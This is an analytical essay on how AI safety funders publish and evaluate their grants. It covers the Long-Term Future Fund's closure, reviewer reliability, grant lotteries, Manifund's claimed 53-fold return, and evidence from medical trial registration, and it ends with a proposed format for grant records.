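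The managers closed the fund in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, wrote that he and his colleagues could do more valuable things with their time. Another reason they gave was that some of their favourite grants were awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity to which the fund belonged. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics took extra legal effort or put the charity's reputation at risk. Publicity may have increased the risk to its reputation, but Parikh didn't say so, and the fund had stopped publishing detailed reports more than two years earlier.

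He also explained why the managers didn't hand the fund to a new team. They thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should build its own reputation. Donors had evidently trusted the people more than the procedure. A longer series of written reasons might have preserved more of that judgement after those people left.

EA Funds has promised more regular reporting from the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It plans to list public grants in the database and to publish quarterly reports with totals by subject and size, an assessment of impact, and explanations of representative grants. If the staff and a recipient agree to keep a grant private, the fund will leave it out of the database but count it in the totals. This is a good compromise, since readers can see how much of the fund's work is private without learning who the recipients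 are. If the staff choose the representative grants, however, they will be tempted to pick ones that are easy to explain, so a random draw would be more convincing.

The fund has a full-time head, which should help. It asked readers to judge it by its reports rather than its launch announcement, and the first report is due before the end of 2026. On 1 November the database still contained none of its grants, but it also had no third-quarter grants from the other EA Funds.

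### Open calls and their reviewers

Academic researchers are more used to competitions in which specialists score proposals. The British government launched the Alignment Project at the end of July 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that by February 2026 it was backing some 60 projects with a fund of £27m, which would average about £450,000 each. Researchers who applied at the start waited several months. Winners can also get computing power and continuing advice from the AI Security Institute's scientists, so the funder may influence the work after choosing it.

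The institute selects projects through its existing grantmaking process, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, handles the administration. Business Today quotes OpenAI's assurance that its contribution does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of projects that can be funded. The expert advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Kolter's position doesn't contradict the company's assurance, but it makes it important to know whether advisers help choose projects and whether he recuses himself when OpenAI has an interest. Applicants can learn little from the list of advisers about who will read their proposals.

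Schmidt Sciences also names its advisers. The board of its programme on trustworthy AI includes Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, and JueYan Zhang, whose own fund takes no open applications and is among the field's least public grantmakers. His role may be sensible, because few people in the field have his experience, but applicants who turn to an open call to escape the network may still meet some of the same people.

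The foundation publishes a directory of the researchers it supports, and in 2025 it announced more than $10m for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. But by 1 November 2026 it had announced no winners from that year's three calls for AI safety research. Two had closed in May, with decisions due in the summer, and a joint call with Google DeepMind and others had closed in August, with decisions due in the autumn. Applicants to the first call had been waiting more than five months, whereas Coefficient took six weeks to decide on $160m for Resolution. The programme's head, Michael Belinsky, left in July, which may have contributed to the delay.

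Schmidt Sciences had also removed the call for research on trustworthy AI from its website. An archived copy survives, but readers shouldn't have to search for it to compare the eventual winners with the published criteria, and leaving the page up would be easy.

### How reliable reviewers are

No published study in AI safety seems to have tested whether several experts with written criteria choose more reliably than one regrantor with a strong opinion, though many people assume they do. The best evidence comes from the NIH, the American medical research funder, and at first it appears to conflict.

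Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, gave 25 real cancer-research applications to 43 reviewers on four panels modelled on the NIH's own. The reviewers saw the original versions of all 25, of which the NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and nine only after revision. In the scores they gave before any discussion, two reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than two reviewers of different applications. They also disagreed about how to score weaknesses, so similar lists of them could receive quite different scores.

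In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that review panels' scores help predict what funded researchers will produce. They examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha accounted for each researcher's previous publications, grants and institution, so the panels weren't just rewarding well-known researchers.

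Both studies can be right. Pier and colleagues tested whether individual reviewers agreed about a few applications that were all good enough to win funding eventually, while Li and Agha tested whether a panel's final score predicted anything across a huge number of grants. Very noisy scores can show little agreement on a few applications and still have some predictive value across many grants.

The table shows how often reviewers would give the better of two applications the higher average score if their errors were typically twice as large as the real differences in quality between applications. In a "clear gap" the two applications differ by one standard deviation of quality, and in a "small gap" by 0.3.

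| Independent reviewers for each application | Correct when the gap is clear | Correct when the gap is small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 54% |
| 3 | 73% | 57% |
| 12 | 89% | 64% |

With one reviewer and a small gap in quality, the better application wins 54% of the time. That would look like chance in a study of 25 applications but would be unmistakable in a study of 130,000. Reviewers appear to agree even less if the funder discards weak applications first. In this example, real quality accounts for 20% of the variation in individual scores across all applications. If discarding the weak ones cuts the variation in quality by 90%, that share falls to about 2%, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

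Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed more than 100,000 of the NIH grants in Li and Agha's data, keeping only those with scores in the best 20%. They found that scores within that group were a poor guide to which projects would be most productive. Panels are probably good at rejecting bad proposals but not much use for separating the tenth-best from the fifteenth-best. This matters for funders with little money, because they have to choose among the top proposals.

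In the same example, a regrantor might do better, but only with applicants she knows. If knowing the applicant halves her typical error, her opinion is as good as the average of four ordinary reviewers, and she will choose correctly 76% of the time when the gap is clear. This advantage disappears if friendship biases her, and three strangers who read every proposal will do better on applicants nobody has heard of. A large funder could use outside reviewers for the whole pool and add a knowledgeable person's written opinion where one exists.

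This evidence may not carry over well to AI safety. Citations and patents are a rough measure of success even in medicine, and a test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model may never produce either. Reviewers who learned the same mistaken method can also agree and still be wrong, as many heart specialists were about the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats.

AI systems could cheaply provide extra reviews of proposals. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial in which staff ran a funding cycle as usual, then gave the decision makers AI-written reports before they finalized the shortlist. The reports raised points that human reviewers had missed about borderline proposals. This is encouraging, but the gain shown in the table depends on reviewers making independent errors. If every reviewer starts from the same AI report, adding more reviewers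 won't correct its mistakes.

### Drawing lots

Because expert scores are such a poor guide in close cases, some research funders decide those cases by chance. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund any that are clearly outstanding, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for some exploratory grants since 2013, and the British Academy adopted a version for small research grants in 2022.

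grantmaking.ai's round would have suited one. Its reviewers could have picked the ten best of their 91 endorsed projects and drawn the other 23 from the remaining 81, giving each a 28% chance. They would have saved hours of argument over small differences, and knowing an applicant would have counted for nothing in the draw. Other funders would also have found the results easier to interpret, because a project that loses a draw has still passed review.

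A lottery is a bad idea if reviewers can recognise exceptional projects. If one of those 81 would do more good than all the others combined, reviewers with even a slight ability to spot it should use that ability, and supporters of hits-based giving think such projects matter most. Reviewers also have to remove any dangerous proposals before the draw. Outsiders can check that the draw was fair only if the funder publishes the list of entrants beforehand, which means naming people who may not be funded.

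## Whether public funding records make results easier to assess

The case for publishing more about grants is that outsiders could better judge both the funders and the research. These two claims need separate evidence, because a funder's care in choosing grants does not guarantee sound research, and even a careless funder can pay for a correct proof.

If an AI safety paper comes with its code and uses a model that anyone can download, a reader will learn more about the result by rerunning the experiment than from any grants database. But she won't learn from rerunning it what else the team tried, what it set out to show, or who had an interest in the answer. Suppose a paper reports that a detector catches hidden triggers in one model 90% of the time. If the team promised in its grant proposal to test five models, she should ask what happened with the other four.

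### Sempere's review of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is a rare attempt to follow up a whole batch of grants. It covers the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every recipient had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the effective altruism forum for each recipient, consulted few other people, and sorted the grants into five groups.

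| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six obscure grants did too, the figure would be 74%. Weighted by grant size, the range is 41% to 76%. Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found a little disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

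Sempere's post doesn't define "expected", so a grant could count as a success because little was hoped for from it. The two grants he describes in detail show how hard success is to judge. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but said the real test was whether the videos produced researchers or donors or changed society more broadly, which nobody had measured. The other grant was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere relied largely on its organiser, who said the money had kept the centre open until 2020 and that it had since supported itself financially.

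Sempere also wrote an assessment of each grant he reviewed, which he showed to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish. He thought most of the unsuccessful recipients had taken reasonable risks, and that a public verdict might distress them or make others treat them badly, especially if he was wrong. As a result, readers can check only two of his 23 ratings.

The fund's written reasons helped Sempere, although he found some of them opaque. He mainly lacked a record of results. At first he took a recipient's absence from the internet as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these cases, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A less persistent reviewer would have underrated the fund. Recipients were already sending reviews of their work to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Sempere suggested using those to make later evaluations easier.

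His results are weak evidence about the fund's later years. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its former chair, and most of its managers changed over that period.

### Evaluating the funds themselves

Giving What We Can uses some private files to assess whether donors can rely on a fund's judgement, but it doesn't follow up every grant. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes six such evaluations, which took about ten researcher-days each, with much of that time spent on planning and correspondence.

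Giving What We Can recommended the Long-Term Future Fund. It found that the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process and room for more money, and it knew of no clearly better way for a donor to reduce catastrophic risks. But it wanted the fund to answer applicants faster and to record more and better reasoning about its grants. It attributed both problems mainly to the fund struggling to keep up with a surge of applications.

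The criticism of the fund's records is important because it applies to internal records as well as public ones. If nobody wrote down the reasons for a decision, the funder can't publish them and a new manager can't learn from them.

The recommendation's finding of "no clearly better alternative" compares this fund with the other options and doesn't establish that its grants achieved much. Giving What We Can found no good reason to prefer this fund to Longview's public one, or the reverse, and split its own catastrophic-risk budget equally between them. It disclosed a conflict of interest, having helped to start the Longview fund in 2022 and written that fund's grant reports.

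By the autumn of 2026 both recommendations had lapsed because both funds were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the organisation approached eight possible replacements, but only one, Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for evaluation. The organisation lists three catastrophic-risk funds as options for donors but doesn't recommend any of them yet. It will hold most donations made to its own catastrophic-risk fund from October onwards until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027.

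Giving What We Can doesn't explain why each of the other seven funds was unready. A fund can be unready because it is new, is reorganising, or has nobody free to answer questions, so being unready doesn't show that it was hiding something. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, has agreed to an evaluation but needs to make some grants first. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the old fund's good result doesn't transfer to its successor, which has new full-time managers and a narrower remit.

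An evaluation of this kind can therefore become outdated when a few people change jobs. If records named the person who recommended each grant, as Manifund's do, a donor could follow a grantmaker's results from one employer to the next. That would have been useful in 2026, when several experienced grantmakers moved between funders.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund judges its own grants differently. *when you donate can matter more than where*, a 2026 post by its staff, estimates what its early grants to the research group Timaeus would now be worth if Timaeus were a start-up. It concludes that about $143,000 from 2023 would now be worth $7.6m, more than the $5.2m that the whole regranting programme has cost.

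1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. In 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits 20% of that, or $32m, to Timaeus.
3. Dividing $32m by $599,700 gives 53.
4. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6m.

This works as a valuation only if Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year, as the post assumes. If donors always buy a fifth, an organisation that raises $600,000 is worth $3m and one that raises $32m is worth $160m, so value is proportional to the amount raised.

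However, the post leaves out dilution, which reduces earlier investors' share of a company when it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept only 51% of their stake, and the $143,000 would be worth $3.9m. The claim that this one project pays for the whole programme fails if Timaeus had sold more than about 12% in each round.

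The 20% is also a guess, which Manifund calls conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The original answer would be $19m at 50% and $1.9m at 5%. Only $108m of Resolution's grant is unconditional, and using that figure gives an answer of about $5.2m, even before any dilution.

The more basic problem is that the calculation counts research funding as a research result. By the same method, Timaeus's 2023 donors had a roughly sixfold return in 2025, when Coefficient gave it $3.5m, and a 53-fold return a year later. Timaeus's research may well have improved, but Coefficient had also decided to spend much faster. If Coefficient had doubled Resolution's grant, Manifund's return would have doubled without any new findings about neural networks.

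Manifund can reasonably reply that the later funding is still informative. Coefficient had already funded Timaeus, could read three years of its papers, and presumably wouldn't have put $160m into a merged organisation if it thought half the founding team was weak. Start-up investors also value a young company by what the latest investor paid. Manifund also compares one winner with the programme's whole budget, which allows for the possibility that every other grant was worthless.

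All of this is some evidence that the regrantors chose well. But a start-up's valuations are eventually tested by whether anyone buys its product, while a research charity can keep raising money from people who share the same mistaken view. The later funders also may not have judged Timaeus independently. *manifund 2025 regrants* says that early public comments from two regrantors "likely helped" Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, Manifund's openness helped Timaeus grow but made that growth a weaker test of the regrantors' judgement.

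Paying funders for such successes increases the danger. A commenter on the post suggested extending the idea behind speculation grants, so that part of a large funder's grant to a project would repay the small funder that backed it first. At present, a small funder may avoid a project because it expects Coefficient to pay. The scheme would give the small funder a reason to act quickly, but also a reason to fund whatever Coefficient is likely to want, even if it thought another project was better.

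Manifund's 2026 fundraising appeal includes some better evidence. In 2023 its regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who used the money to release a software library for studying the inside of neural networks. Other researchers now use it widely. A sceptic can check this by looking for papers that use the library, without relying on how much money Bloom later raised.

### What changed when heart trials had to declare their aims

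AI safety has no good before-and-after study of whether public records improve research, but medicine has one that comes close. Since 2000, American researchers have been able to list their clinical trials in a public government register, where they state what they will measure before they know the results.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) counted how many of 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

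| Published | Registered in advance | Trials | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | None | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | All | 25 | 2 (8%) |

One likely reason is that researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. A researcher who checks ten independent measures has about a 40% chance of finding at least one on which the drug appears to help. If she had to name one measure in advance, her chance would be 5%.

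Kaplan and Irvin found a hint of this in the later trials, where 12 of the 25 had a significant positive result on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If the trial researchers had been free to present those results as their main findings, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

Ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute's own staff became closely involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations, such as tougher comparisons in the later trials, since about 60% of both the earlier and later trials tested the treatment against a placebo. But with 55 trials from one institute, they don't claim that registration caused the drop.

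The study also shows that knowing what a trial had promised to measure was far more useful than knowing its researchers' financial ties to industry. Before 2000, only one of the 30 papers reported such ties. Later papers usually included a disclosure, and every one that did revealed at least one author who had consulted for industry. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Readers couldn't use these interests to tell one trial from another, because nearly all the trials had the same kind.

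### Registered Reports

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a format, used by psychologists, in which a journal reviews a study's question and methods before the researchers do the work. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. They can add analyses they thought of later but have to label them.

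Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports.

Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so some of the gap probably comes from unpublished negative results or from analyses that researchers adjusted until they got a positive result. But Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers may use Registered Reports to test riskier ideas, because the journal will publish even a negative result. Researchers who choose the format may also be more careful than average.

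The gap is much smaller in studies that include ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan but get no promise of publication. *Preregistration in practice* cites one comparison in which 64% of preregistered papers reported positive results, against 79% of other papers, and another in which the figures were 48% and 66%. Both comparisons included some Registered Reports among the preregistered papers, so the effect of posting a plan alone may be even smaller. Like ordinary preregistration, a public grant record fixes the aim in advance, but a researcher with a disappointing result still has to find the time to write it up and a journal willing to publish it.

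Registering trials lets readers notice missing results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that researchers published 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative results. At those rates, if half of 100 trials were positive, journals would contain 73 trials, two thirds of them positive. A reader with a full list of trials would know that 27 were unpublished and could ask about them.

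But public registers can be incomplete. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, only 9% to 25% of completed trials from before 2007 had results on the American register. For trials from 2007, when the register gained a results database, the figure was 36%. Some of the missing results were presumably in journals, but readers had to search for them, as Sempere did.

### Why AI research is a harder case

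Most AI research differs from a heart trial. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a dialogue between two invented philosophers about whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of computers' use of human language, should preregister their studies. One of the philosophers is sceptical for several reasons.

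He argues that many projects begin with curiosity about a model rather than a particular hypothesis. In 2019, for instance, researchers exploring a language model trained on many languages made two findings they could hardly have listed beforehand. The model could apply what it learned in one language to another, even one with a different script, and this worked best between languages with similar structures.

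It is also hard to say when an AI study starts. A medical researcher has to register a trial before assigning the first patient to a treatment, and can't secretly run it first. An AI researcher can often try an idea quickly and for little money, see that it works, and then register it as a prediction. Most papers in the field also reuse existing datasets, so researchers may already know roughly what the data contain.

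A strict register could even encourage bad behaviour. Søgaard and colleagues imagine two researchers who expect one technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a rival is better and reports it, vaguely implying that she had expected this. Bob gets the same result but keeps trying new datasets until his favourite wins. Ann has misdescribed her reasoning, while Bob has misled readers about which technique works. If a register made researchers feel bound to their first hypothesis, more of them might act like Bob. The dialogue's answer is to let researchers relabel a planned test as exploration.

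The other philosopher replies that researchers needn't register exploratory work, and that checking a plan early makes more sense as experiments on large models become expensive. Some evidence also suggests that planning ahead doesn't make research dull. Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment in which 353 scientists rated Registered Reports and ordinary papers on 19 qualities. The scientists rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

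AI safety includes both exploratory research and tests of specific claims. A researcher studying how a neural network represents deception needs freedom to change direction, because a detailed plan would be obsolete within weeks. But if a company wants to rely on a monitoring system because it catches 95% of sabotage attempts, someone should have set the test cases and the pass mark before testing it.

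For exploratory work, a grant record would show that someone studied the question and roughly what they hoped to learn. For a test, it could link to a proper plan. It also has an advantage over voluntary registration because the funder needs a description of the project before it pays. Researchers can't easily wait until everything has worked before writing that description, although many will already have some early results when they apply.

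### What a useful record would contain

The most useful record would be short enough for busy people to fill in. The table lists six entries and what a funder might reasonably withhold from each.

| Entry | What a reader could check | What the funder could delay or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Whether the results answer the original question | Details that would help an attacker |
| Amount and dates | What the attempt cost, and whether it is still running | The exact date, if timing is sensitive |
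| Reasons | Whether several funders relied on the same evidence | Referees' names and doubts about individuals |
| Forecast | Whether the grantmaker knows how uncertain she is | The forecast itself, until the grant ends |
| Conflicts of interest | How much to discount praise from the funder or recipient | Private people's names, but not the kind of tie |
| Outcome | What the money produced, including failures | The recipient's name, for small personal grants |

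An entry for a hypothetical grant might read, "We granted $120,000 for twelve months from January to test whether a method can find hidden triggers in three named models. We will call it a success if it finds at least 80% of them, and we think there is a 30% chance of that. Two specialists liked the idea, one of whom used to supervise the applicant." A year later somebody would add, "The method found 55% of the triggers. The researcher has stopped work on it and published the code." Another team could use this record even if the researcher never wrote a paper.

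Of the six entries, funders seem least likely to publish forecasts. Even Manifund's index of its regrants has no place for a prediction or a result, so readers have to open each project's page to look for an update.

Forecasts are especially useful for judging funders who back projects that will probably fail. If a grantmaker gives each of 50 grants a 10% chance of success and all of them fail, she was probably too optimistic, since that would happen only 0.5% of the time if her forecasts were right and the projects were independent.

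Publishing a forecast immediately could do harm. A researcher whose funder publicly gave her a 10% chance of success might struggle to hire anyone, while a forecast of 90% might persuade other funders to stop checking for themselves. Registered Reports let authors register an approved plan under a temporary embargo. A funder could do the same with its forecasts and its franker reasons, then release them when the grant ended, and readers would know that nobody had rewritten them.

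A funder could give every grant a public number and leave the recipient's name out of the small ones. If the research led to a paper, the recipient could cite the number, and readers could then connect the result to its original aim. If it led to nothing, the funder could record that in the entry without embarrassing the recipient. In a small field some people would guess who the recipient was, so this wouldn't protect someone in real danger. A funder could count grants to people in danger only in its totals, as the Transformative AI Fund plans to do.

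Conflict-of-interest disclosures and statements of a grant's aim lose most of their value if they are late. Readers need to know about a conflict when the research comes out, because that is when they decide how far to trust it. The funder needs to record the aim before the work begins, even if it publishes the aim later, because otherwise the recipient can describe whatever happened as the plan.

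Keeping such a record would take far less time than writing full explanations. At half an hour per entry, the Long-Term Future Fund would have needed about 130 hours for its 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Recipients could write the outcomes themselves, as they do on Manifund, though the funder would have to remind them, and some would never answer. For those grants, the funder could enter "no report received", so the next reviewer would at least know that somebody had asked.
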